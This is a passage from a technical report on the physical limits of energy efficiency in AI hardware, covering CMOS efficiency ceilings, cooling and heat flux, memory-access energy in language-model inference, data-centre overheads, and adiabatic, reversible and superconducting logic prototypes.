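| All four | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 17 |

Together the changes lower the ceiling by a factor of 24, though none lowers it by more than about a factor of three on its own. In the final row, each signal has about 110 electrons, nearly all on the wire, which is close to Frank's limit. A ceiling of 17 times the H100 is therefore consistent with Ho and colleagues' equation, and reaching 200 times requires progress on several of these quantities at once.

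Other omissions make the ceiling look higher than it is. The model includes only wires inside the arithmetic unit, not the traffic between that unit and memory. Ho and colleagues themselves put the present energy of sending one bit across a chip at 600 femtojoules (fJ, 10⁻¹⁵ J), nearly as much as a whole FP16 operation on the H100. The model also has no separate term for repeaters, the gates that boost signals along a wire. According to Markov, repeaters made up 50 to 80% of all gates in high-performance chips in 2014.

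The assumed number of switches, N, is the assumption most likely to err in the other direction. Efficiency is inversely proportional to N, so a chip that needed only 30 switches for an FP4 operation would be ten times as efficient as one that needed 300. Much of the H100's silicon is memory and circuitry for other formats, so the tenfold overhead that Ho and colleagues infer from its transistor count may be too high. Dally's figure of 22% for instruction overhead in AI chips also suggests this. But removing overhead alone can't bring N near 30, because nine-tenths of the multiplier would also have to stay idle in each cycle. That may be unrealistic for a unit that gets new numbers every cycle.

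Besides reversible and analog circuits, Ho and colleagues exclude optical wiring, engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, and chips that compute inside their memory. A product that uses any of these could exceed the ceiling even if they calculated it correctly.

### Rival estimates

Frank and Edwards (2023) estimate a much lower limit in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*. They conclude that conventional logic had only about a twofold improvement left on the industry's roadmap, and about an eightfold improvement left before thermal noise became a problem.

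Their unit is the logic node, which is a gate's output together with everything it has to charge. They estimate its energy starting from a single channel, the strip of silicon that carries a transistor's current. A transistor has one to four channels, and the simplest gate has two transistors. Wires, stray capacitance, larger transistors and the inputs of the next gates multiply the energy by a further 30 to 40. A node therefore needs thousands of kT even when each channel has only a few tens of kT, the level at which noise begins to matter. They expect the energy of a typical node to stop falling by about 2030, at around 0.2 fJ (about 48,000 kT).

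Lowering the voltage would help in this model too. At 0.245 V, a node at the end of the roadmap would use 40 attojoules, a sixth of its energy at the standard voltage. That voltage happens to be the midpoint of Ho and colleagues' range, and their midpoint energy there for one switch and its wire is 0.36 attojoules, less than a hundredth of Frank and Edwards' figure. Part of the difference arises because a node drives several transistors, not one. The rest comes from capacitance, because Frank and Edwards keep the proportions of real circuits, while Ho and colleagues let both transistors and wires shrink towards the size of atoms.

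The eightfold limit applies only to the energy of logic nodes, so better chip design could make whole operations more efficient still. Efficiency rose about 42,000-fold between ASCI Red and Frontier, the supercomputers that led the TOP500 in 1997 and 2022. Frank and Edwards attribute a factor of 200 to lower gate energy and a factor of about 208 to the rest of the design. If designers could still reduce the number of switches per operation threefold, as in Ho and colleagues' central case, efficiency could improve about 24-fold in total.

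Frank's 2005 paper gives a similar limit for FP64. Frank estimated that the best possible machine built with the technology of the time would perform about 10¹⁰ operations per joule, using signals of 10,000 electrons at about 1 electronvolt each. Cutting the signal to 100 electrons would raise that to 10¹² FP64/J. On the trend at the time, chips would have reached that limit by 2015, but no chip has yet exceeded it. The H100, released in 2022, has a rated FP64 efficiency of 9.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/J, about a tenth of the limit. The 2005 paper doesn't independently support the 2023 estimate, because Frank is an author of both.

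Estimates that start from an ideal switch leave far more room for improvement. Zhirnov and colleagues calculate a minimum of about 3 kT for one switching event, which is the energy needed to lower a barrier, restore it and move one electron across. If the signal has to reach four other gates, it needs at least four electrons and 6 kT. Real logic circuits at the time used about 24,000 kT, or 4,000 times as much. The lecture *Switching Energy in CMOS Logic* compares an ideal 0.7 kT with about 35,000 kT for a simple logic gate made of transistors with 45 nm gates.

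Zhirnov and colleagues' minimum assumes a barrier of about kT, at which a switch gives the wrong result nearly as often as the right one. With a barrier of 40 kT, their formula for a gate that drives four others gives 240 kT, or 10⁻¹⁸ J. This is the top of Ho and colleagues' range for energy per switch, which suggests that the top is more realistic than the middle.

Zhirnov and colleagues also provide evidence that wires account for more of the energy than the model's midpoints imply. They compared the switching energy of a single transistor with the average energy per active transistor in real processors. In a 1994 Intel Pentium, the two were almost equal, at 123 and 130 fJ. In processors with features of 22 to 65 nm, the transistor accounted for only 20 to 30% of the total, compared with nearly half in the calculation by hand. Interconnect and leakage accounted for most of the rest.

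DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues estimated in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* (2016) that computers used 100 to 10,000 times as much energy as the thermodynamic limit of roughly kT per logic operation. They expected this gap to close within a few decades if efficiency kept growing near its historical rate. Their range doesn't conflict with the lower estimates because it measures the distance to a thermodynamic limit rather than to a working CMOS circuit.

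*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) gives the nearest limit in recent work, describing state-of-the-art systems as approaching a CMOS floor of around 100 fJ per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues as one of two sources, but their central estimate is 3.4 fJ for an FP16 operation and 0.2 fJ for an FP4 one. The paper doesn't state a precision for its floor. At FP16, 100 fJ would leave room for a sevenfold improvement on the H100. At FP4, the Rubin site already uses only about 71 fJ per operation, including power for the rest of the site, so 100 fJ can't be a floor for low-precision arithmetic.

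Another 2026 calculation, by Mamaluy and colleagues, is closer to Ho and colleagues' estimate. It puts the minimum energy at about 100 kT per switching event. Present transistors use 30 to 50 attojoules, which leaves room for a 70- to 120-fold reduction, similar to the nearly seventyfold reduction in Ho and colleagues' central case. The calculation does not cover whether wires can improve as much.

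| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | FP16 operation, wires in the arithmetic unit | 207-fold from H100 |
| Frank and Edwards | Logic node with present proportions | 8-fold from 2023 |
| Frank, 2005 | FP64 operation, 100 electrons per signal | 10-fold from H100 |
| Katti and colleagues | Operation of unstated precision | 7-fold from H100 if FP16 |
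| Mamaluy and colleagues | One switching event | 70- to 120-fold from 2026 |
| Zhirnov and colleagues | Ideal switch driving four others | 4,000-fold from about 2011 |

For FP16 arithmetic on conventional chips, a reasonable range for the ceiling is 10 to 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The low end needs only modest changes to present circuits, while the high end needs voltages well below 0.5 V, wires several times shorter than today's and signals of about ten electrons. Nobody has shown that a large processor can work reliably under those conditions, so Ho and colleagues' central estimate is better read as an optimistic case than as one with a 50% chance of being reached.

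## Heat removal and data movement in working hardware

The CMOS ceiling describes an arithmetic unit that always has its data ready. In a real machine, cooling limits how densely designers can pack these units, and fetching a number from memory can take hundreds of times as much energy as using it once. Cooling has little effect on computation per joule, but data movement greatly reduces it.

### Heat flux in current machines

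The H100's heat flux of 86 W/cm² is calculated as if all 700 W came from the processor, but some comes from the memory chips beside it. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of memory power in three H200s, which pair the H100's processor with faster memory and have the same 700 W rating. At full reading speed, the memory drew an average of 248 W. That leaves at most 452 W for the processor, or 56 W/cm².

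NVIDIA has since raised the power of its chips mainly by adding silicon. The B200 is rated at 1,000 W and has two dies of roughly 8 cm² each, so its heat flux is about 62 W/cm². The B300 has the same die area and is rated at 1,400 W, or about 88 W/cm². A site with Rubin GPUs has 2,500 W for each GPU. Even if all of that became heat in the GPU's two large dies, the flux would be only about 156 W/cm².

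Power density has risen more at the rack level. NVIDIA's fan-cooled DGX H100 server holds eight 700 W GPUs, draws about 10 kW and stands 36 cm tall, so a rack of four draws about 40 kW. A liquid-cooled GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs at up to 1,200 W each. Epoch AI estimates that the other parts of these servers add 53% to the GPUs' power, which brings the rack to 132 kW. That is about 20 W per square centimetre of the rack's footprint, which is about 0.65 m².

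### What cooling systems can remove

Air cooling and heat pipes are close to their physical limits, according to *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (2026), and more than 20% of high-performance computing systems have begun to use liquid cooling. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which coolant flows through metal plates and passes its heat to water that releases it outdoors. Immersion cooling instead submerges the whole module in an electrically insulating liquid, which takes heat from every exposed surface.

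With a cold plate, heat has to cross the chip's packaging before it reaches the coolant. Microfluidic cooling shortens that path by running the coolant through tiny channels in the silicon. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft test in which it performed up to three times better than existing methods. *Two-Phase Boiling in a Replaceable Embedded Heat Sink* (2025) traces the idea to researchers who removed 790 W/cm² through channels etched in silicon in the 1980s. *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* cites a later design by van Erp and others that exceeded 1,000 W/cm². *From Grid to Chip* gives about 3,000 W/cm² for the best experiments.

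| Chip or experiment | Heat flux (W/cm²) |
|---|---|
| H100, air-cooled 350 W version | 43 |
| B200 | 62 |
| H100, 700 W version | 86 |
| B300 | 88 |
| Silicon microchannels, 1980s | 790 |
| Microchannels, van Erp and others | Over 1,000 |
| Embedded microchannels, best experiments | 3,000 |

Present AI chips therefore run at a few per cent of the highest heat flux removed in a laboratory. The H100 dissipates 86 W/cm² and performs 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule, which gives 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per square centimetre. At 3,000 W/cm² the same circuits could perform 35 times as many if they could run that fast, but each operation would still use 0.7 pJ. Pumping the coolant would add little, since it took only 0.9 W/cm² in the experiments. Supplying the electricity would be harder, because an H100-sized chip at 3,000 W/cm² would draw 24 kW, or about 35,000 amperes at 0.7 V.

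Better efficiency also makes cooling easier. A chip at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the efficiency ceiling would need less than 4 W to match an H100's performance, so its heat flux would be under 0.5 W/cm².

### Dark silicon

When a chip has more transistors than its cooling system can support at full activity, some must stay off. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. It results from the end of Dennard scaling, because each generation doubles the transistors on a given area but cuts the energy per switch only 1.4-fold. If the clock rate and heat flux stay the same, the share of transistors that can switch at once falls by a factor of 1.4 with each generation. After four generations, it is about a quarter of what it was.

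Designers fill dark silicon with circuits that don't all run at once, such as memory, where only a small part is active at any moment, and specialised arithmetic circuits. A program that uses the H100's FP16 circuits, for example, leaves its FP64 circuits idle. This can improve efficiency, because a specialised circuit uses less energy per operation than a general one. Better cooling would let a designer run more of the chip at once, which would make it faster but not more efficient.

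### Stacking chips

Stacking chips shortens the wires between them, which saves energy, but also puts more heat under the same surface. Air cooling mainly removes heat from the top of a stack and does little for hot spots inside it.

Suppose that each of n layers produces a heat flux q, that all the heat leaves through the top, and that the bond between neighbouring layers has a thermal resistance r. Heat from the bottom layer crosses every bond, heat from the next layer crosses all but one, and so on. The bottom layer is then hotter than the top by

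ΔT = q × r × n(n − 1)/2

if the resistance of the silicon is small. A bond 20 micrometres thick that conducts heat as poorly as glass has a resistance of about 0.2 K·cm²/W. With two layers at the H100's 86 W/cm², the lower one would be 17 °C hotter. With four, the bottom one would be about 100 °C hotter, and the cooler on top would have to remove 344 W/cm².

Coolant channels between the layers would avoid this build-up, because each layer's heat could leave through a nearby channel. But channels take up room, which lengthens the vertical wires that stacking is meant to shorten. Memory is much easier to stack than processors. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind in AI chips, consists of stacked memory dies joined by vertical wires. The H200's six stacks of eight memory layers produce 248 W, or only about 5 W per layer.

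### Temperature and leakage

Cooling slightly improves computation per joule by reducing leakage. Cutting an ideal transistor's leakage tenfold requires an extra 60 mV of threshold voltage at 300 K and 72 mV at 360 K (87 °C). With a 300 mV threshold, leakage is therefore about seven times as high at 360 K as at 300 K, doubling roughly every 22 °C. The real increase is steeper because the threshold voltage also falls as the chip warms.

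Leakage also heats the chip, which causes more leakage. Suppose 70 W of a chip's 700 W is leakage and each extra watt warms the chip by 0.05 °C. Warming it by 1 °C adds 2.2 W of leakage, which warms it by another 0.11 °C. Each round of warming is about a ninth of the one before, so the temperature settles. If cooling were about nine times worse, each round would be as large as the last and the chip would overheat.

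Keeping the same chip 22 °C cooler would halve its leakage and save 35 W, or 5% of its power. This saving is useful but much smaller than the tenfold or greater improvement that may still be possible in CMOS.

### The energy of fetching a number

The energy needed for arithmetic has fallen much faster than the energy needed for memory access. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) compares figures for 45 nm and 7 nm chips. An FP32 operation used 3.7 pJ at 45 nm and 1.31 pJ at 7 nm, while reading 64 bits from DDR, the standard memory of PCs and servers, stayed at about 1,300 pJ. A memory read therefore used as much energy as about 350 operations at 45 nm and 990 at 7 nm.

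| Action | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| FP32 operation, 45 nm | 3.7 |
| FP32 operation, 7 nm | 1.31 |
| 64-bit read from on-chip cache, 45 nm | 10–100 |
| 64-bit read from HBM | 250–450 |
| 64-bit read from DDR | 1,300 |

HBM uses less energy than DDR because it sits millimetres from the processor. In the H200 measurements, which provide a check on the HBM figure, the memory delivered 4.52 terabytes a second on 248 W. That is 6.9 pJ per bit, or about 440 pJ for 64 bits, including the energy used to keep the memory on and refresh its contents.

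Most of this energy goes into moving bits along wires. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a processor for running language models, puts the energy for opening a row of memory cells at only 0.18 pJ per bit when a program reads data in order. Moving a bit takes 0.2 pJ for each millimetre within a memory die and 0.15 pJ for each layer of the stack it crosses. Olgun and colleagues measured the effect of charging the wires in 36 older HBM2 chips. Power was 29% higher when every signal on an internal bus changed with each transfer than when none did.

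Wires inside a processor use about as much energy per millimetre. Dally estimates that adding one bit takes as much energy as sending it 10 micrometres, and he gives 0.032 pJ for a 16-bit addition. Together, these figures also imply 0.2 pJ per bit per millimetre, or 3.2 pJ to send a 16-bit number 1 mm. At that rate, the 0.6 pJ that Ho and colleagues give for sending a bit across a chip would send it only 3 mm, so their figure is probably low for a chip nearly 3 cm wide.

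A common illustration of memory energy uses 5 pJ per bit, so reading one 16-bit number takes 80 pJ. If the arithmetic circuits use 0.15 pJ per FP16 operation, one read takes as much energy as about 500 operations. The next table updates both figures. The H200 rows use the measured memory energy. The Rubin rows use 6.73 pJ per bit, the estimate from Olgun and colleagues' model for the next generation of memory, HBM4, at full speed.

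| Memory and arithmetic | Read one number (pJ) | One operation (pJ) | Operations per read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, FP16 circuits alone | 80 | 0.15 | 530 |
| H200, FP16 circuits alone | 110 | 0.15 | 730 |
| H200, whole chip at FP16 | 110 | 0.7 | 160 |
| HBM4 and Rubin site at FP8 | 54 | 0.14 | 380 |
| HBM4 and Rubin site at FP4 | 27 | 0.07 | 380 |

Lower precision reduces the energy used for both arithmetic and data movement, so it doesn't fix the imbalance between them. HBM4 alone doesn't fix it either. The model, which extrapolates from HBM2 measurements, projects that HBM4's energy per bit at full speed will be within 0.1% of its predecessor's at one standard voltage setting, and 6% lower at best. Improvements in manufacturing could reduce it further.

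Published figures for the same memory also differ. *RPU* gives 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3E, the memory used in the H200, which is half of what the H200 measurements imply. The lower figure may leave out standby power or assume data that cause few signals to change. The measured value is safer for estimating how much energy a working machine uses.

### How reuse hides the cost

Even a read that takes a lot of energy adds little per operation if the program uses the number many times before discarding it. Matrix multiplication makes this reuse easy. Suppose a chip keeps a b by b block of results in its own memory while it multiplies two large matrices. It reads b numbers from each matrix, multiplies every number in the first set by every number in the second, and adds the products to the block. The chip therefore does 2b² operations for the 2b numbers it reads, or b operations per number.

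With b = 1,000, a read of 110 pJ adds only 0.11 pJ to each operation. But the block's size grows with the square of b, so ten times as much reuse takes a hundred times as much on-chip storage. This is partly why AI chips devote so much silicon to memory. Training benefits fully from reuse because it processes thousands of words at once with the same model weights (the numbers a model learns).

### Why language models often cannot reuse data

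A language model generates one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, a standard model uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition. A model with 70 billion weights at FP16 takes up 140 GB. Reading all the weights takes 7.7 J at the H200's measured memory energy, while the 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations take 0.1 J at the chip's rated efficiency.

The processor is also idle most of the time. The H200's peak memory speed is 4.8 terabytes a second, so the chip can read 2.4 × 10¹² weights a second and perform 4.8 × 10¹² operations with them, which is 0.5% of its peak FP16 speed.

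NVIDIA in effect tested this explanation with the H200, which kept the H100's processor and improved only the memory. The H200 ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing. Its memory was only 1.4 times as fast, so the rest of the speedup probably came from its larger memory capacity, which lets it serve more users at once.

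Batching, or serving users together, is the main way to reduce the energy spent reading weights. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to everyone's next token. With 80 users, reading the weights takes only about as much energy as the arithmetic, but every user waits longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published in November.

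| Requests at once | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second per user | Wait for first token (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 |

The waits are 90th percentiles, so one user in ten waited longer. Serving 1,536 requests raised total output 61-fold. Energy per token would have fallen by the same factor if the equipment drew the same power in both tests, but the saving was probably smaller because busy processors draw more power.

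Batching is also limited because some data belong to only one user. To avoid reprocessing the text for every new token, a model stores intermediate results for each earlier token and reads them all back each time. In the 70-billion-weight Llama models, these results take up about 0.33 MB per token at FP16. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 33 GB, and reading it takes 1.8 J for each new token, or 18 times the energy of the arithmetic with the weights. Adding more users doesn't reduce this energy per token unless they share the same text.

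AI agents make such long texts common. Koparkar (2026), writing for NVIDIA in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, explains that the tokens from each step of an agent's work become input to the next. The 1.8 J is not a physical minimum, because designers can shrink the stored data with lower precision or a different model architecture.

### Peak and delivered efficiency

In a large AI data centre, the GPUs draw only about 41% of the power, according to Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate for GB200 systems at peak operation. The servers draw 1.53 times as much as their GPUs, all the computing equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole site draws 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. Multiplying these ratios shows that the site draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs.

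| Use | Share of site power |
|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 41% |
| Other parts of the servers | 22% |
| Network and other computing equipment | 9% |
| Cooling, power losses and lighting | 29% |

The figures come mostly from specifications and reference designs, so individual sites will differ. The last factor is an average of 1.44 from a survey of large data centres and 1.35 from an estimate for AI sites. Air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

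The chips also run below their peak speed. If a training run reaches 40% of peak while the site draws full power, it gets 0.41 × 0.4, or 16%, of the chips' rated computation per joule. For chips with the H100's rating, that would be 2.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J. Text generation with small batches can be far less efficient.

Because of this gap, peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to how much useful work a chip can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an alternative index that compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Inference Performance Index*). By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*). Each unit of peak computation therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for this work. The index measures capacity, so the gain per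 joule could be larger or smaller.

Koparkar reports a bigger jump in NVIDIA's own measurements, with a Vera Rubin rack doing up to 30 times as much agentic work per megawatt as its predecessor, the GB300 rack. At 30 to 35% a year, peak computation per joule would take 11 to 13 years to rise thirtyfold, so most of the gain must come from elsewhere, presumably memory, communication and software. The thirtyfold figure is a maximum, and the ratio depends on response speed. At a speed the GB300 rack can barely reach, it can serve only a few users at a time, so almost any improvement looks enormous.

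### Gains that need no better transistors

For training, removing every overhead and reaching peak speed would raise delivered efficiency about sixfold, equal to six or seven years of progress at recent rates. Nobody will achieve the full gain, but cutting the site overhead from 1.4 to 1.1 would save a fifth of the power, and raising chip use from 40% to 60% of peak could improve efficiency by up to another factor of 1.5. Together, these changes could nearly double the computation per joule.

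Memory can also become more efficient, because much of its energy goes into moving data over distance. *RPU* proposes a smaller kind of HBM, with 768 MB per module and shorter internal paths. It would use 1.45 pJ per bit, down by a factor of 2.4 from the figure the paper quotes for HBM3E, but its price per gigabyte would be 1.8 times as high. Doing arithmetic inside the memory avoids more of the data movement. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* gives an example in which this cuts the energy of an operation from 3,010 to 170 pJ, even though the arithmetic itself uses twice as much energy. Such designs could help text generation more than training, since reading memory can dominate the energy used to generate text.

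If memory doesn't improve, it will cancel much of the benefit of better transistors. At Ho and colleagues' central ceiling, an FP16 operation takes 0.0034 pJ, so a 110 pJ read would use as much energy as 32,000 operations. A program that performs 1,000 operations for each number it reads uses about 0.8 pJ per operation today, with 0.7 pJ for the operation itself and 0.11 pJ for its share of the read. With transistors 200 times as efficient and the same memory, it would still use about 0.11 pJ per operation, only a sevenfold improvement.

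## Prototypes that depart from conventional chips, and the brain as a comparison

The CMOS ceiling applies to chips that represent numbers as digital signals, send them along metal wires and turn the energy of each signal into heat. Engineers have built machines that lack one or more of these features. Their measured gains are small or apply to a narrow task, while gains of a hundredfold or more come from calculations and simulations.

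### Charging a wire slowly

An adiabatic circuit turns less than ½CV² into heat each time it switches. In an ordinary gate, the whole supply voltage V is across the transistor when charging begins, and the charge loses energy as it passes through. An adiabatic circuit raises its supply voltage gradually, so the wire's voltage follows closely and the voltage across the transistor stays small.

Suppose the supply rises steadily from zero to V in a time t. The wire takes a charge of CV, so the current is CV/t. A current I through a resistance R gives off heat at a rate of I²R, which makes the total

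(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

RC is roughly the time the wire would take to charge if the voltage were applied all at once, and the formula holds when t is much longer than RC. A ramp lasting 20RC loses 10% of ½CV², and one lasting 200RC loses 1%.

The supply voltage then has to fall just as gradually, so that the charge flows back into the supply. The supply is usually a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between an inductor and the chip's capacitance. Because it also sets the circuit's timing, engineers call it a power clock. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, give two further conditions. A transistor must not turn on while there is a voltage across it, and it must not turn off while current flows through it. A circuit that breaks either rule loses energy in proportion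 to CV² in every cycle, however slowly the voltage changes.

Leakage limits how much a designer can gain by slowing down. If the transistors leak a power P, the loss per cycle is about

a/t + P × t

where a is RC²V². The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, and a slower circuit uses more energy, not less. Cutting the leakage to a quarter only halves the minimum.

### Why the logic has to be reversible

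Reversible logic avoids the Landauer bound, but its more immediate benefit is that it lets a circuit recover the charge on its wires. To return a wire's charge, the circuit must open a path from the wire to the falling supply, and only if the wire holds a 1. Another signal must control that path, so the wire's value must still be available elsewhere in the circuit. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains that if the circuit has discarded this value, the charge drains to ground and its energy is lost. Erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit therefore wastes energy on the order of CV², which Thornton estimates is about a million times kT ln 2.

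This makes reversible logic useful long before chips get near the Landauer bound. It also means a designer can't recover most of the energy just by putting a ramped supply on an ordinary chip. Many practical circuits recover part of the energy without being fully reversible.

Łukowski and colleagues simulated circuits of this kind. A transistor returns the charge to the supply, but it stops conducting once the supply falls below its threshold voltage. With a 1 V supply and a 0.3 V threshold, 9% of the stored energy stays behind and later drains to ground. Lowering the threshold reduces this loss but increases leakage. In their simulations, low-threshold transistors were better above roughly 100 MHz and standard ones below it.

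### The price in area and speed

Most adiabatic circuits carry each signal on a pair of wires, one for the bit and one for its opposite, so that one wire or the other charges in every cycle. Thornton says this roughly doubles the number of devices. In the design Łukowski and colleagues used, a NOT gate has six transistors, compared with two in ordinary CMOS.

Timing also requires extra gates. Each gate takes a quarter of a clock cycle to pass on its result, so signals that go through fewer gates have to be delayed to arrive with the others. In a circuit that compares two 4-bit numbers, 11 of the 22 gates only delay a signal. Fully reversible circuits need still more gates and wires to hold intermediate results and then undo them.

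The simulated savings in a 16 nm process were 5.2-fold for a NOT gate, 4.9-fold for a 2-bit multiplier and at most 2.1-fold for the comparator. These figures assume that every gate in the conventional CMOS circuit switches in every cycle. If the CMOS gates switched in only one cycle out of five, a fivefold advantage would disappear, because an adiabatic gate charges a wire every cycle regardless of the data. In a typical chip, only about 10% of the transistors switch in a given cycle, although the share is higher in a busy multiplier.

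Slow operation matters less for parallel work such as AI. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes an argument by Hannah Earley, who in 2022 worked out how a reversible computer's heat depends on its speed. Running twice as many chips at half the speed keeps the output the same and halves the adiabatic loss per operation. Cooler chips can also sit closer together, which shortens the wires between them.

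At 2023 prices, a second H100 would cost $30,000 and save at most $1,500 of electricity over five years. The argument for adding chips to save electricity becomes much stronger if chips get cheap relative to power, or if a site can't get more power at any price.

### The missing inductor

*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as intended, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell. The paper argues that the main obstacle was the inductor in the power supply, a problem engineers had identified by 1993.

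An adiabatic chip has to charge about as much capacitance as the CMOS chip it replaces, so nearly as much power flows in and out of it. It saves energy by passing that energy back and forth with a resonator instead of drawing new energy each cycle. A resonator with quality factor Q loses 2π/Q of its stored energy per cycle, which is about 30% at a Q of 20 and 0.2% at a Q of 3,000.

Łukowski and colleagues simulated an oscillator as the power supply, assuming off-chip inductors with a Q of 20. It used 1.34 milliwatts at 3 GHz and 0.9 V and could drive 256 gates on each of its four outputs with little distortion, which comes to 0.44 fJ per gate per cycle. A NOT gate at its best setting used only about 0.1 fJ, so the supply would lose several times as much energy as the logic uses. Their fivefold gain excludes this loss. They also found that replacing an ideal supply with the realistic one changed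 the NOT gate's energy by less than 2%, but that comparison counts only the energy the gate draws, not the oscillator's losses.

DeBenedictis proposes inductors made from superconducting films that store energy in the motion of electrons instead of in a magnetic field. They can sit close together without interfering, but they work only when cold. He calculates that one layer of these inductors would be enough for Horse Ridge, a chip that controls quantum computers at 4 K and uses at most 165 milliwatts. Converting an NVIDIA B200 would take hundreds of layers. The first users of adiabatic logic may therefore be people who already need cold electronics.

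### Frank's calculations and Vaire's chip

Michael Frank began working on reversible chips in 1995, when he joined a group at MIT that had started building prototypes. According to Quanta Magazine, those chips didn't save energy in practice, and interest faded around 2000 because ordinary chips were still improving quickly. Frank later resumed the work at Sandia National Laboratories, which sent a fully adiabatic test chip for manufacture in 2020.

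Frank and Edwards calculated in 2023 how much energy fully adiabatic switching could save with the transistors that the industry's roadmap expects by 2037. A logic node running at 0.245 V would dissipate about 0.1 attojoules, which is 2,400 times less than conventional CMOS at standard voltage and about 400 times less than conventional CMOS at 0.245 V. Conventional CMOS uses the least energy at a still lower voltage, and the adiabatic node would dissipate about 100 times less than that.

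The hundredfold figure is the fairest because designers of ordinary chips can also trade speed for energy. It applies to a chip that gives off only about 0.01 watts per square centimetre, several thousand times less than an H100. At 0.1 attojoules per node, such a chip could still perform about 10¹⁷ node operations a second per square centimetre, compared with about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ for a conventional chip at standard voltage and the H100's heat flux.

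Frank and Edwards call their results preliminary. They leave out leakage through the transistors' gates and the extra circuitry that reversible designs need, and they assume thermal noise causes no trouble at 27 kT per channel. Their resonator's Q of about 3,000 comes from a simulation with a simplified load.

Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley co-founded and Frank later joined, has measured a complete system. Its Ice River chip puts the resonator and the reversible logic on the same piece of silicon. Before the test, Clarke reported in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that simulations predicted a 50% energy saving. He describes a 22 nm process, several generations behind the leading chips, and deliberately simple logic made up of adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a chain.

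In tests in August 2025, Vaire's experimental reversible chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives results for two parts of the chip at 500 MHz. Compared with an abrupt supply, energy use fell by a factor of 1.77 in an array of capacitors and 1.41 in an adder. The adder's saving is 29%, which agrees with the Science News figure.

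| Result | Evidence | Conditions | Energy gain over CMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and Edwards, logic node | Calculation | 0.01 W/cm², 2037 transistors | About 100 |
| Łukowski and colleagues, NOT gate | Simulation | 100 MHz, 16 nm | 5.2 |
| Łukowski and colleagues, multiplier | Simulation | 100 MHz, 16 nm | 4.9 |
| Łukowski and colleagues, comparator | Simulation | 500 MHz, 16 nm | 2.1 |
| Ice River, capacitor array | Measurement | 500 MHz, 22 nm | 1.77 |
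| Ice River, adder | Measurement | 500 MHz, 22 nm | 1.41 |

Gains shrink as the circuits become more realistic. In an earlier model, Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) estimated about a tenfold improvement in switching energy for 32 nm transistors, well above anything yet measured. A 1.41-fold gain equals little more than one year of ordinary progress at 35% a year. Ice River is still important because it recovered more energy than its power supply wasted. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

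FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and the company's second design focuses on the logic. Vaire also says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Thornton is more cautious. He thinks adiabatic logic is unlikely to suit general-purpose processors, but expects it to suit repetitive arithmetic that keeps the hardware busy, with conventional circuits handling control. AI accelerators fit that description well.

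### Superconducting logic

Superconducting circuits have no resistance and switch with Josephson junctions, thin barriers between two superconductors. They can avoid both the minimum voltage that CMOS needs and most of the energy it uses to charge wires. The most efficient kind, the adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron, also changes state gradually. According to Thornton, it has better open design software than any adiabatic version of CMOS.

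Takeuchi and colleagues at Yokohama National University measured an 8-bit adder of this type in 2019. At 5 GHz and 4.2 K, it dissipated about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ J per junction, or 24 kT at that temperature, and about 1.5 attojoules per addition. A perfect refrigerator would need about 70 W to remove 1 W of heat at 4 K, but a real one may need 1,000 W, which would bring the total to about 1.5 fJ per addition. Dally's figure of 32 fJ for a 16-bit addition implies about 16 fJ for 8 bits, so the superconducting adder would still use about a tenth of the energy. That is a larger measured gain than any from adiabatic CMOS, but it excludes the memory and the links to room temperature.

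Size is a greater problem than refrigeration. The same group built a 4-bit processor with just over 20,000 junctions, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Junctions and the loops of wire between them are micrometres across, and superconducting memory is far less dense than ordinary memory. A language model's weights would therefore have to stay in warmer memory, and every transfer would use energy and bring heat into the cold part of the machine.

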